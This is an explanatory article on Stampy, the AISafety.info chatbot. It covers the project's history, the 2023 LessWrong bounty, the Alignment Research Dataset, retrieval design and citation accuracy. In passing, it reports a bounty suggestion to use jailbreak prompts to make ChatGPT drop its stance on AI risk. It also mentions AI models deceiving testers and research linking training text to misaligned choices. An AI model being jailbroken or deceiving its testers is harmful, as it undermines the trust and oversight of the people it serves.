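# Stampy, the AISafety.info chatbot that answers questions about AI alignment

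## From Discord bot to chatbot: the project, its people and the 2023 bounty

Stampy is a free chatbot that answers questions about the risks of advanced AI and research to reduce them. It is part of AISafety.info, a question-and-answer website started by the science communicator Rob Miles, and is also available at chat.aisafety.info. A visitor types a question in ordinary English and gets a short answer with links to the articles, papers and forum posts behind it. According to markov's *AI Safety Chatbot* (2023), the team wants it to help newcomers to AI safety as well as researchers and engineers who need to get up to speed on a particular topic. Newcomers are harder to serve because they are much less likely to notice a wrong answer than an engineer from a neighbouring field.

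AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. Stampy's answers on the subject come from a language model, a program trained on text that writes a continuation of whatever text it receives. Such a program can present false or unsupported claims as fact in fluent prose, which is called hallucination. Stampy's developers try to limit this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a method that Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020 in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. The software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question, then gives them to the language model with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. This reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. In AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, the team warns that Stampy will sometimes make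 things up and advises readers in doubt to check the sources it cites.

### From YouTube comments to a website

The name Stampy is older than the chatbot. Miles makes YouTube videos about AI safety, and viewers were leaving more questions than he had time to answer well. In a 2021 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *AI Safety and Solutions*, he said he had recently opened a server on Discord, a group-chat service, for his hundred or so financial supporters. To help with the questions, he had added a bot named Stampy. Every few hours, the bot copied a viewer's question from YouTube into a Discord channel. Members discussed it, agreed on an answer and told the bot to post it on YouTube.

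"Stampy" refers to a thought experiment that Miles had presented years earlier on the YouTube channel Computerphile. A stamp collector builds a machine whose only goal is to obtain as many stamps as possible. The machine has an accurate model of the world and compares every message it could send over the internet by how many stamps each would bring in. Buying from other collectors brings in some, taking over the world's printers brings in far more, and turning everything that contains carbon, including people, into stamps brings in the most. The harm comes from the collector specifying a goal that left out everything else people care about, not from malice.

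Replies went out on Miles's own channel, so he wanted some assurance of quality. The bot sent a reply only after members had put enough stamp-shaped reactions on it. How much a stamp counted depended on the score of the member who gave it, which in turn depended on the stamps that member's own replies had earned. This definition is circular, since Ann's score may depend on Bob's while Bob's depends on Ann's. Miles therefore had a program solve for all the scores together as a system of linear equations, with his own score fixed at one. Google's original PageRank algorithm ranked web pages in much the same way, counting a link from a page for more if well-ranked pages linked to that page.

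The first Stampy relayed questions to people and sent back the replies they wrote, after several people had approved each one. The later chatbot, also called Stampy, writes its own answers, and nobody reviews them before the user sees them.

Volunteers around the server later built a permanent collection of questions and answers at stampy.ai. They also ran regular forum threads where beginners could ask about AI safety without fear of looking stupid, and reused the exchanges as material for the collection. Some people told them that a stamp-collecting mascot would put off serious readers, and the site eventually moved to the plainer address AISafety.info. To improve the writing, the project ran two three-month "distillation fellowships", in which small teams of paid editors turned alignment material into short, readable answers.

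By mid-2023 the AISafety.info team had largely settled who would do what, as it explained in a funding application, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI* (existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). Miles was to be quality control manager. Steven Kaas led the fellows, five to ten people working remotely, and developed ways to keep their answers accurate and engaging. A community manager who goes by plex had kept the project going for two and a half years, which puts its start around the end of 2020. Chris Canal, who had experience in machine learning and in running software teams, was to lead the developers, who until then had worked on the site in their free time.

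### The $5,000 bounty

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the LessWrong user ArthurB offered $5,000 for the best chatbot anyone could build by the end of the month (*Speed running everyone through the bad alignment bingo*, 2023). LessWrong is a forum on reasoning and AI where much writing about alignment first appears.

ArthurB had noticed a wave of people, some of them influential, who were encountering the idea of existential risk from AI for the first time and raising the same stock objections. Some people in the field thought it pointless to teach them, because coordination is too difficult and only solving alignment will help. ArthurB saw some merit in this, but argued that a better-informed public could make the leading developers slightly more careful, change which opinions count as respectable and gain a little time. ArthurB added that LessWrong readers had probably not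 discovered these ideas unaided either, so an argument against outreach would also imply that they were not useful. This last point is fair, but it shows only that explanation works on the sort of person who ends up reading LessWrong, and leaves open whether a chatbot would work on anyone else.

ArthurB thought the simplest remedy was a long FAQ. Few newcomers will read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky's book-length series of essays on reasoning, or the explanatory articles on the website Arbital, but they might read a list of answers. A chatbot could do better still and would take a weekend to build. The builder would index LessWrong, Arbital and similar sources by meaning and connect the index to ChatGPT. The model would be instructed to list search queries for relevant material, compose an answer reflecting "the content and opinion of the data", and answer "with infinite patience". ArthurB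 added that the builder might need jailbreak prompts, which get a model to depart from its training, in case ChatGPT fell back on soothing remarks about AI risk.

ArthurB wanted a chatbot that would patiently explain one body of opinion. That roughly suits a newcomer who wants to know what people worried about AI believe and why, but a newcomer who wants to know whether those people are correct would also need to hear from their critics, and ArthurB's plan did not provide for that. In the post, ArthurB's whole answer to whether the project might make things worse was "No, you're overthinking this". When a commenter called this an unreasonable attitude, ArthurB replied that many people on LessWrong suffer from analysis paralysis, that a program for talking to people would not have huge consequences, and that trying it would give some indication of how helpful it was.

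The Stampy project already had similar plans. According to a commenter who described them, the project so far used language models only for search. In the medium term it wanted a conversational agent that would search the alignment literature and write a reply from the results, probably using a model fine-tuned (trained further) on that literature. The bounty seems to have sped up this work, because the team soon entered a working version at chat.stampy.ai. It summarised the site's own answers and selected documents from the Alignment Research Dataset, a large collection of writing on alignment. The team described it as a very early prototype whose conversational side still needed considerable work. A contributor who goes by ccstan99 appears to have been central to the chatbot, since their GitHub profile features its code, along with the code for the site's language tools and for the project's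 copy of the dataset.

Other entrants also used the project's work. Thomas Broadley followed a suggestion from a commenter named Max H and adapted a ready-made example from LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to documents. He loaded it with the articles from AISafety.info. Three students at McGill University, Henri Lemoine, Thomas Lemoine and Fraser Lee, built AlignmentSearch, which answered questions using the Alignment Research Dataset and cited its sources. An entrant named johnathan posted a submission on Discord.

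One contestant who failed wrote an account of the attempt, which involved working through the night until 4:30 in the morning. The part that stores and searches documents ran on the first try. The contestant then struggled to see exactly what text the toolkit was sending to OpenAI's server and what was coming back, and without that could not compare prompts and improve the answers. ArthurB had been right that a weekend was enough to get a chatbot of this kind running, but making it good was a separate task.

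The prize went to laserfiche, a programmer who had earlier described in the thread a working offline program that joined OpenAI's models to the entire alignment dataset. ArthurB announced the result, calling the entry the best submission and also the only one, although the thread contains links to four others. ArthurB may have overlooked some of them. The McGill students, for example, had first sent theirs by private message on Twitter. The announcement gave no criteria and did not compare the chatbots' answers, so the award is very weak evidence about which chatbot would have served a beginner best.

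The contest mattered more for the cooperation that followed. In a comment preserved in *All of laserfiche's Comments + Replies*, the winner thanked ArthurB and offered to help the other teams, naming ccstan99 and johnathan. Broadley and TheBayesian both said they would contact Stampy. TheBayesian, who had posted the AlignmentSearch entry, hoped to build some of its functions into Stampy's chatbot. A joint demonstration on 13 April 2023, recorded in the slides *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023), featured five chatbots: Stampy, AlignmentSearch, the entries by Broadley and johnathan, and AlignmentGPT, whose builder is listed only as Craig and may or may not be laserfiche. The presenters wanted a chatbot that avoided hallucinations, cited sources for further study, allowed back-and-forth conversation, and limited jargon by matching its language to the user's level. Their next steps included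 "integrating implementations", which did happen at least for AlignmentSearch. On 22 December 2023, markov's post announcing the Stampy prototype described it as building on the students' work.

A commenter on the bounty had asked for this sort of merger, hoping for fewer education providers and more uniform language across the field. With uniform language, beginners don't have to learn several names for the same idea, but a mistake in the shared account reaches all of them.

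### FAQ, plain GPT-4 or retrieval

One commenter in the thread preferred a FAQ or a list of good responses to a chatbot, both for personal use and for sending to other people, and expected carefully curated information to remain much more valuable than even a fairly good bot. Someone replied with a link to AISafety.info, which already offered this. Another commenter thought the project's existing chatbot was very weak but the website worked quite well as a collection of edited answers, where visitors could add a question or raise the priority of one that was waiting. Max H wrote that a chatbot's success would depend on the choice of documents, and that LessWrong probably contained many bad opinions on alignment that a builder should leave out.

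There was also a case for using GPT-4 with almost no custom software. GPT-4 had just come out with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of about 8,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. One commenter had found that this was nearly enough to fit most of Yudkowsky's essay on why AI is likely to prove lethal, followed by an instruction to answer as a researcher who agreed with it. A version with a 32,000-token window was coming and would fit more and better documents. Another commenter predicted that plain GPT-4 with the largest window would beat any custom solution, and thought the only other worthwhile goal was a bot small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

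The prediction was reasonable, and context windows have become much larger since. In 2023, though, a window could hold one long essay but not a whole library, so somebody had to choose the essay before knowing the question. GPT-4 also cost money to use, and ArthurB suggested handling the expense with small payments for a hundred queries or limits on how often each visitor could ask. The commenter who proposed pasting in the essay had also tried a search-based product with three sources and got poor results. This was partly because it had so few sources, and partly because it only searched and summarised, whereas a beginner needs someone to turn the material into a digestible argument. The second problem applies to any chatbot built on retrieval, however many sources it has.

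The argument over fine-tuning began when someone posted replies from an imitation of Yudkowsky on Character.ai, a site where users create chatbots with personalities. Asked which goal a dangerous AI would most likely have, the imitation first proposed something abstract such as happiness or justice, then killing everyone, and on a third try said it might be getting smarter or making more copies of itself. ArthurB thought the site used its own fine-tuned models, weaker than ChatGPT, and insisted that the bounty was for something else. Another commenter believed the characters rested mainly on short descriptions by their creators, plus human feedback. ArthurB described the retrieval approach as "more interpolating over an FAQ, and less reproducing someone's cognition", and argued that its answers stay close to a summary of the relevant texts and, when wrong, are more likely to be irrelevant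 than to contradict what people on LessWrong generally think.

For a newcomer, this is the strongest argument in the thread, because someone with no background can often tell when an answer misses the question but seldom when a confident, relevant answer is false. But the argument holds only as far as the model sticks to the passages it receives, and ArthurB offered no test of whether it would.

### Written answers and the long tail

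The project pursued both a FAQ and a chatbot. In the funding application, AISafety.info proposed that human-written answers would cover the most common questions, while a chatbot, which the team also called an "automated distiller", would handle the "long tail" of questions that are each rarely asked but together make up a good part of what people want to know. An editor can justify spending an afternoon on an answer that thousands will read, but not easily on a question that comes up twice a year. Having a program draft those rarer answers on demand takes little work by comparison.

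The arrangement is sensible, but it means that visitors with unusual questions get the least checked replies, because the chatbot answers without an editor's prepared text. The literature on those questions may well be thinner too. The team acknowledged that quality might never become high enough for a full launch. It also acknowledged that the site might do harm by spreading views common among AI safety researchers, if those views were mistaken or if readers came away convinced that AI will be powerful but not that it is hard to align.

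In autumn 2023 the team held what it called a soft launch, inviting criticism on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum before any larger push through Miles's YouTube channel. The site then had 280 answers, with hundreds more in draft. One reader with no expertise in AI went straight to the section for newcomers and got stuck on its first sentences, which described AI systems as increasingly capable. The reader wanted to know what they were capable of. The team agreed that the section needed more text and links. A chatbot can respond to such a question immediately, without waiting for someone to revise the page, so it can be useful for more than rare questions. The prototype that followed in December handled far more than those. According to *AI Safety Chatbot*, the language model always wrote the first answer, and the human-written ones appeared underneath as suggestions for what to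 ask next.

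## The library Stampy searches: the Alignment Research Dataset since 2022

Stampy's language model generates answers from passages in the Alignment Research Dataset. The model also retains much from its own training, but the links in an answer lead to documents in the dataset. A beginner who follows the team's advice to check the sources is therefore checking Stampy against the same collection it drew from, and the check will share any bias in that collection.

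Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues built the library at the sixth AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work on research projects, and described it in *Researching Alignment Research* (2022). They built it with researchers in mind, arguing that alignment researchers publish so quickly and in so many places that the field is hard to survey and young researchers have trouble entering it. They hoped the collection would support a search service for relevant literature, among other things. One of the builders later wrote that someone on OpenAI's alignment team had used it and that, to their knowledge, Anthropic had used it for evaluations.

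### How the camp team found the papers

The team started from a bibliography of AI safety papers compiled by early 2020, then added papers from other bibliographies and from their own reading. They preferred to miss a relevant paper rather than include an irrelevant one. They also added posts from the Alignment Forum (a site for alignment researchers, closely tied to LessWrong), along with blogs, books, newsletters and recorded talks. Speech-to-text software transcribed the talks, and volunteers corrected the transcripts.

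Version 1.0 came out on 4 June 2022. According to its documentation, *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, each record of a paper from arXiv, where researchers post papers before journal publication, had a "citation level". Papers the team had chosen as alignment research were level 0, papers cited by those were level 1, papers cited by level 1 papers were level 2, and so on.

When Kirchner and colleagues counted the arXiv papers by year, alignment research seemed to be shrinking, although the number of posts on the Alignment Forum was growing fast. They suspected that their strict list had missed recent papers, so they trained a classifier to look for them. A model called SPECTER turned each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Logistic regression then converted a weighted sum of those numbers into a score between 0 and 1, with the weights fitted to give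 level 0 papers high scores and level 1 papers low ones. The team trained the classifier on 80% of the papers and tested it on the rest.

The classifier's AUC was 0.75, which means that it scores a random alignment paper above a random paper that alignment researchers merely cite about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a moderate result on a difficult test, because the cited papers are often about neighbouring topics. The classifier rejected quantum physics papers much more easily.

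The team then scored the papers in arXiv's artificial intelligence category. After looking at how Alignment Forum posts scored and skimming some of the papers, they set the cutoff at 0.75 (the AUC was also 0.75, by coincidence) and added the 4,621 papers above it. Adding these papers turned the apparent decline into rapid growth.

These additions were less certain to belong in the dataset than the original list. In *add loader script*, an early change to the public copy, O'Connell kept a note that the team could not be sure the machine-selected papers were about alignment. The copy therefore included full text only for papers that someone had labelled by hand, and O'Connell's loading program skipped any record without text. The current list of fields no longer includes the classifier's score or the hand label, so a user of the public copy can't tell from a record how confident anyone was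 that the paper belonged there.

### What the Stampy volunteers changed

In September 2022, ccstan99 described in *AI Alignment Literature* starting a new project with other software engineers from Stampy, some of whom had decided to work on AI safety full-time. They planned to make the dataset searchable "for AI alignment researchers". The project began to serve beginners later, when the team connected the dataset to the chatbot.

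By the December 2023 prototype, the volunteers had pruned the collection to favour quality over quantity. They had also set up a process that regularly fetched new articles from chosen sources, opened a form where anyone could suggest a document, and moved the records into a database that checked their metadata (details such as title and date).

The later lists of sources show some of the pruning. They no longer have separate entries for two sites that had them in O'Connell's loader: Qualia Computing, a blog about consciousness, and Wait But Why, a popular website whose long illustrated essays introduced many people to superintelligent AI. Few people asking about alignment will miss Qualia Computing. Dropping Wait But Why is more questionable because it was one of the few sources written for general readers, though the team may have kept its AI essays as individual documents.

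### What the library contains

The volunteers publish as StampyAI. Their code is in the GitHub repository StampyAI/alignment-research-dataset, and a downloadable copy of the documents is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. The Hugging Face page, StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, gives the size as 14,271 entries, a count from around August 2023, when the team last edited the page. The files listed in StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, most of them uploaded about three months later, give a rough idea of the mix of documents.

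| Kind | What it includes | Size in megabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | Alignment Forum (80), LessWrong (56), Effective Altruism Forum (29) | 165 |
| arXiv papers | Research papers on or near alignment | 117 |
| Special documents | Individually chosen papers, reports and books | 70 |
| Blogs and newsletters | 17 websites, including those of OpenAI, DeepMind and individual researchers | 56 |
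| Video transcripts | Rob Miles's channel, recorded talks, a reading group | 21 |
| Reference and teaching material | Arbital, course readings, the journal Distill, an online textbook | 10 |
| AISafety.info's own answers | Human-written answers for beginners | 1 |

Stampy searches short blocks of text, and a book supplies far more of them than a blog post, so these sizes are more informative than a count of documents. They are still only approximate, since the files also contain metadata. Forum posts make up more than a third of the total. Of the material written specifically for beginners, the human-written answers make up about 0.2% of the library, and the readings from AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, make up less than 1%. A search can still find a short, clear explanation among thousands of technical ones, but that explanation has to compete with everything else on the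 same subject.

Some of the documents have little to do with alignment. *Self-Fulfilling Model Organisms*, a collection of labelled texts, applies the label "Unrelated" to an Arbital page defining a mathematical operation, a paper about reducing planning time and Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. The label clearly fits the Arbital page, but it is a strange one for *The Precipice*, which is about existential risk and discusses AI. It may have been based only on the book's opening pages. Off-topic documents do beginners little harm, because a search for passages about alignment will usually not return them.

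### From a forum post to a stored record

Suppose someone publishes a LessWrong post about whether an AI would resist being switched off. According to StampyAI's GitHub documentation, *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, a program first gets a list of items from the source, works out an identifying key for each one, and skips those it has already processed. For a new post, it builds a record with seven required fields: an identifier, source, title, authors, full text, working link and publication date.

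A record can have further fields, depending on its source. A forum post's record may include its karma (its score from readers' votes), the number of votes and comments, its length in words, its tags and the date it was last changed. A paper's record may include its abstract, subject categories and journal reference. If the required fields are there, the program saves the record in a MySQL database. A separate command then sends new and changed records to the vector database, which the chatbot searches for passages.

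Forum posts also need certain tags and, according to a LessWrong commenter who explained Stampy's sources, a minimum karma. The team can run a script that finds stored posts without the right tags and marks them as invalid and for removal from the vector database. They can also preview the script's changes without making them.

Filtering by karma takes little effort and keeps out careless writing, and volunteers maintaining the library would find it hard to do without some shortcut like this. But karma measures what the forum's readers liked. A competent post arguing that the forum's regulars are mistaken may get fewer votes than a mediocre one that agrees with them, so the filter probably removes some criticism as well as bad writing.

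People choose the special documents, entering individual web pages, PDFs and ebooks in a spreadsheet, and a script fills in missing details. The team can use this to add a good introduction or a strong objection from anywhere, whatever its karma. Whether these additions correct the library's leanings depends on what people suggest.

### Whose views a beginner will find

On Hugging Face, StampyAI warns developers who might train or fine-tune a language model on the dataset that LessWrong posts have "overweighted content on doom and existential risk". Later experiments give developers some reason to heed this warning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch, with and without ordinary writing about AI. In test scenarios, the models trained with this writing chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained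 on filtered text. The training text came mainly from the general web. The researchers also took labelled documents from StampyAI's dataset, and described naturally occurring positive writing about alignment as rare.

Stampy's developers don't train its model on the library, so this effect doesn't carry over to the chatbot. But the overweighting still affects the answers beginners get, through the search. If someone asks how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, Stampy searches for passages on that question, and the people who have written most about it on these forums are worried. The model can summarise every passage accurately and still give a poor picture of what AI researchers in general think.

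The list of blogs has a similar slant. It includes those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, as well as more moderate researchers and the leading AI companies. None of the 17 belongs to a prominent sceptic of existential risk, a group mainly concerned with present harms such as discrimination, or a government body. The arXiv papers or special documents may include individual papers by such people, but the program is not set to fetch their new work as it does MIRI's. The dataset is in English only.

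The dataset also lacks comments. In a 2026 LessWrong discussion of *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a developer working on StampyAI's code wrote that it did not collect them and called this a major item on the to-do list. Much of the best criticism of a LessWrong post is in its comments. A record of ArthurB's bounty post, for example, would include none of the objections that commenters raised.

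Some subjects within alignment depend on a few writers. Kirchner and colleagues sorted the literature into five clusters, one of which, "alignment foundations", covers basic concepts and formal theory. They found that work in this cluster appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum, was the most unevenly distributed among authors, and was poorly connected to applied research. They also noted that some important topics might have no public documents because researchers thought it dangerous to write about them.

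There is still a good case for an opinionated library. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the respondents regarded the Alignment Forum as their main platform for sharing research. A library limited to journal articles and arXiv papers would look more respectable but leave out much of what researchers in the field have written. Someone who asks Stampy why some people fear AI should also get the reasons those people give, rather than an account from someone who dismisses them.

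Collecting papers more widely doesn't produce a neutral library either. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that began with about 350 papers, to which its creator added roughly 8,000 more that cited at least three of them. Claude then picked out the ones that were clearly about AI safety. The creator acknowledged that the resulting collection of close to 4,000 papers is biased towards the first 350 and has too few blog posts, and thought most of the papers were not substantive. A beginner would gain little from having Stampy search all of them.

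These arguments justify choosing documents by judgement and including a lot from the forums, but not leaving out the critics. A few dozen well-chosen objections, with the best replies to them, would take up almost no space.

### How current the library is

The public copy on Hugging Face was last updated on 16 November 2023, according to a version of the page archived in April 2025. Its files of blogs, video transcripts and course readings are older, dating from around August 2023. In the 2026 LessWrong discussion, the developer working on the code called the copy out of date and said the reasons for hesitating to update it now seemed silly.

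A reader of the prototype's announcement had seen that the dataset was not being updated and asked whether the chatbot was also out of date. The public copy of the dataset can't show whether it was, because the chatbot searches the team's live database. The reader had better evidence, because the chatbot didn't seem to have information about some of the organisations on a published map of the field, but the team may never have added those organisations' websites as sources.

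More recent evidence comes from a website that offers a personalised feed of AI safety research. Its newest item was from 20 April 2026. The site doesn't state where it gets its articles, but many are from sources on StampyAI's list, including MIRI and Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI. It also credits one article from February 2026 to "Stampy aisafety.info". The site very probably draws on the live database. If so, the team's programs were still adding documents more than two years after the public copy stopped being updated.

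The feed is weaker evidence about papers and forum posts because nearly all its recent items came from blogs and newsletters. Several of the governance articles appear to be from MIRI, and one concludes that avoiding extinction requires a global halt to AI development or a working way to impose one. New material can therefore keep the library current but also add to its slant.

A passage's age matters more for some questions than for others. A 2022 explanation of why a machine might resist being switched off can still serve a beginner well, but a passage written even a year ago is likely to be wrong about what AI systems can do now.

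## How a question becomes a cited answer: the 2023 design and its later changes

Stampy's way of answering comes largely from AlignmentSearch, which three McGill students built for the bounty in spring 2023. The students cut the Alignment Research Dataset into blocks of about 220 tokens, or roughly 165 English words. They ran every block through text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so the program could convert a user's question into an embedding and look for the blocks with the closest ones. OpenAI had recently cut the price of embeddings steeply, and processing the whole 1.2-gigabyte collection cost about $50.

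The students attached the author and title to each block because people seldom mention their own names in their writing. Without this information, a search for what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks about a topic would miss much of his own writing on it. AlignmentSearch put the closest blocks into a prompt with the question and instructions on how to cite, then sent it to ChatGPT. Users could also skip the written answer and see only the search results.

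A follow-up such as "but why?" makes no sense without the conversation before it, so the program also sent the user's last four questions and ChatGPT's previous reply. The source passages needed most of the space, so little more would fit. The students considered adding a running summary of the conversation, but expected it to be expensive and to lose most of the information.

They wrote that the answers were far better than those ChatGPT gave without a special prompt, and at least as good as those of GPT-4 and Bing. They judged this informally and gave no scores. One reader asked a very basic question, why people think AI is an existential risk. The reply mentioned a self-improving superintelligence that might turn people into paper clips, added that some people find the problem too vague to worry about, and then defined technical AI safety research. All of this may have been in the retrieved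 blocks, but it would not tell a beginner why anyone expects an AI to behave that way.

The students agreed that the program sometimes had trouble with basic questions, but they saw fewer such errors with the full dataset and thought the problem very solvable. They planned to try HyDE (hypothetical document embeddings), in which a language model first drafts an imaginary answer and the program then searches for blocks that resemble it. This could be particularly useful for beginners, whose questions rarely use the same vocabulary as the papers that answer them. When the AlignmentSearch site later lost access to OpenAI's models, a user who reported the fault was given Stampy's address for the most recent version.

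### The December 2023 prototype

The team's April 2023 slides, *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot*, divided the chatbot into three parts: the library, a service that finds relevant passages and has a language model write the answer, and the page where the user types, which also keeps track of the conversation. With this division, a website, a Discord bot and other people's programs could all use the same answering service.

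The prototype that markov announced in *AI Safety Chatbot* works in two stages. In the first, before anyone asks a question, the team's programs split the stored documents into fixed-size chunks, embed each chunk with an OpenAI model, and put the embeddings into Pinecone, a commercial vector database that quickly finds the embeddings closest to a given one. According to StampyAI's documentation, each embedding in the Pinecone index has 1,536 numbers.

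The second stage begins when a visitor types a question. The software embeds the question and retrieves the closest chunks from Pinecone. It puts them into a prompt for the language model, at first OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, with instructions on how to structure the answer and format the citations. Each chunk is attached to the paper or post it came from, so the software can link to the source without relying on the model to generate the web address. This should prevent most invented references, which are common in chatbots that answer without a search.

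The documents have to be split because a single embedding for a whole book would blur together everything in it. But splitting at a fixed length can cut an argument in the middle. Writers on alignment often describe an objection at length before answering it. If the cut falls between the objection and the answer, the search may return only the objection, under the name of an author who rejects it, and the language model may then present it as the author's own view. A reader who follows the link will find the objection there and will discover the mistake only by reading on.

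### A worked example

Suppose someone asks why an AI would resist being switched off. The table uses invented embeddings of three numbers each instead of the real 1,536. Pinecone scores a chunk by the dot product of its embedding with the question's, multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. For the first chunk, the score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96.

| Text | Invented embedding | Score |
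|---|---|---|
| Question: Why would an AI resist being switched off? | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | |
| Chunk 1: an AI can't reach its goal once someone switches it off | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| Chunk 2: some AI models have deceived their testers | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 |
| Chunk 3: chip factories shut down when the power fails | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 |

The squares of the numbers in each list add up to 1, so the highest possible score is 1. Chunk 1 has by far the highest score. But if the software takes the two highest-scoring chunks, chunk 2 also goes into the prompt, although it doesn't answer the question. A search that takes a fixed number of chunks always returns that many, even when the library contains nothing useful on the subject.

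The score also doesn't depend on whether a chunk is true. A passage arguing that an AI would let people switch it off might score about as high as chunk 1. This is useful when the library contains good arguments on both sides, but it means the search can't filter out mistakes.

The selected chunks then have to fit into the language model's context window. The original GPT-3.5 Turbo had a window of 4,096 tokens, which had to hold both the prompt and the reply. Suppose the instructions take 300 tokens, the question 20 and the earlier conversation 500, and the software keeps 600 free for the answer. That leaves 2,676 tokens for the chunks. If each chunk takes 240 tokens, including its author and title, 11 fit. At the start of a conversation, with no earlier exchanges, 13 would fit.

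With these figures, the model is given about 2,000 words from the whole library before it writes its answer. If the search misses the best explanation, the model can fall back only on what it retains from training, for which it has no source to cite.

### Help for beginners

The prototype offered three levels of difficulty. The students had earlier suggested something similar, a slider that would give beginners more detailed answers and assume less knowledge. In Stampy, the level changes the language model's instructions but not the search, so a beginner and an engineer who ask the same question get answers based on the same chunks.

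This is an easy way to adjust the language, and it probably works well when the chunks contain a clear explanation. When they come from technical papers, the model has to simplify them and may lose an important qualification. The links still lead to the technical papers, so someone who chooses the easiest level may not be able to understand the sources cited in their answer.

The glossary is more dependable because people wrote its definitions in advance, so they can't contain hallucinations. As the answer appears, the software adds one-sentence definitions of common jargon, which readers see by hovering over a term. The announcement's example is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. With these definitions, beginners don't have to ask a separate question about each unfamiliar word.

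The human-written answers that Stampy suggested as follow-ups had a darker background to set them apart from the generated ones. Regular users could learn what the colour meant, but first-time visitors might easily mistake it for decoration.

### New models and human-written answers

In spring 2024, someone from the project wrote on LessWrong that Stampy still used GPT-3.5 but would probably switch soon to Anthropic's Claude 3 models, released that March. They also offered researchers a separate test page for choosing the model and changing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. They didn't make the page fully public because it had little protection against people who wanted to run up the project's bill.

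Stampy was using Claude by the summer of 2024. *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, a review of recorded visits between June and August that year, describes a visitor who asked on 14 July what was behind the chatbot. Stampy replied that it was Anthropic's Claude. A chatbot's account of itself is weak evidence, but the reviewer also treated Claude as the model in use.

Replacing the language model is fairly simple in this design, because the new one receives the same passages as ordinary text. Claude 3 had a context window of 200,000 tokens, nearly 50 times as large as the one in the worked example and enough for hundreds of chunks or several long articles in full. The window's size was therefore no longer the main limit on how much text Stampy could give the model, though cost was still a limit, because AI companies charge by the token.

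The project also changed its embedding model. StampyAI's documentation now lists Voyage AI, a company that specialises in embeddings for search, as the supplier, but gives no date or reason for the change. Changing the embedding model takes more work than changing the language model because embeddings from different models aren't comparable. The team would have had to embed the whole library again before searching it with the new model.

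For beginners, a change in when Stampy generates an answer probably matters more than either of these. The prototype generated a first answer even to questions that the site's editors had already answered well. This was still happening on 25 June 2024, when a visitor typed "What is instrumental convergence?" (the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and continued operation). The visitor got a generated answer, although AISafety.info had a human-written one that would have appeared if the visitor had picked the same question from the site's suggestions. The reviewer proposed that the software recognise such questions by their meaning and offer the human-written answer.

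AISafety.info's explanation of the chatbot now describes a similar rule, in which Stampy gives a human-written answer when the site has one and tries to generate an answer only when nothing matches. The page doesn't specify how close the match has to be. If it has to be very close, small differences in wording would still lead to generated answers. A looser rule might give someone who asks whether an AI would resist being switched off a well-edited page on the different question of whether people could switch it off.

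The new rule is still a clear improvement, since beginners tend to ask the same questions. It also returns the chatbot to the division of labour between editors and language model that the team proposed in its 2023 funding application.

### Do the sources support the answers?

Stampy's main safeguard against hallucination is that readers can check its sources. In the December 2023 announcement, the team promised "accurate inline citations" but also warned that the chatbot might give inaccurate or inappropriate information despite its references.

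A link shows where a claim might have come from. The language model has to choose what to take from the passage, reword it and attach the right citation, and it can make a mistake at each step. It can also write a statement from what it learned in training and then attach a document that looks suitable. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) adopts a strict definition, under which a citation is faithful only if the cited document influenced the statement.

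For a beginner, this strict kind of faithfulness matters less than whether the source supports the claim. If Claude defines instrumental convergence from memory and cites a chunk that contains the same definition, the reader loses nothing. But the remembered version may go further than the chunk, for example by turning one author's suspicion into an established result, and the citation then gives that author's authority to a claim the author didn't make.

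Two studies of commercial AI search tools give an idea of how often citations fail. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), Seo, Jeong and colleagues put 11,200 questions to ten models with web search. The questions came from 28 question-and-answer communities on subjects such as medicine, law and programming. The researchers downloaded the cited pages where they could and had another language model compare each citing sentence with its page. Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% misrepresented their source, and the rate for individual models ranged from 12.3% to 44.9%. Most sentences were either fully supported by the cited page or not supported at all.

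The language model that made the comparisons agreed well with human judges on a sample. However, the researchers downloaded the pages themselves, and the search tools may have given the answering models different versions or extracts. Some sentences that seemed unsupported may have had support in the text those models received.

The other study, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), covered AI search engines and "deep research" tools, which search repeatedly before writing a long report. For each statement in an answer, the researchers recorded which sources it cited and which sources supported it. Among the deep research tools, between 40% and 80% of citations were accurate. The researchers found that 97.5% of statements from Perplexity's deep research tool had no support in any source it listed. That figure is hard to believe without further checks, especially because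 the language model that judged support agreed only moderately with human annotators.

Neither study tested Stampy, which differs from these tools in ways that probably help. It searches a selected library instead of the open web, and its software puts the passages directly into the prompt. A Claude model also had the lowest error rate in *Verified Misguidance*, although not necessarily one that Stampy has used. But a selected library mainly improves the choice of sources, and Seo and colleagues found that choosing good sources and representing them accurately were separate abilities. GPT-5 rarely cited an unsuitable kind of source, yet 42.3% of its citations misrepresented the source.

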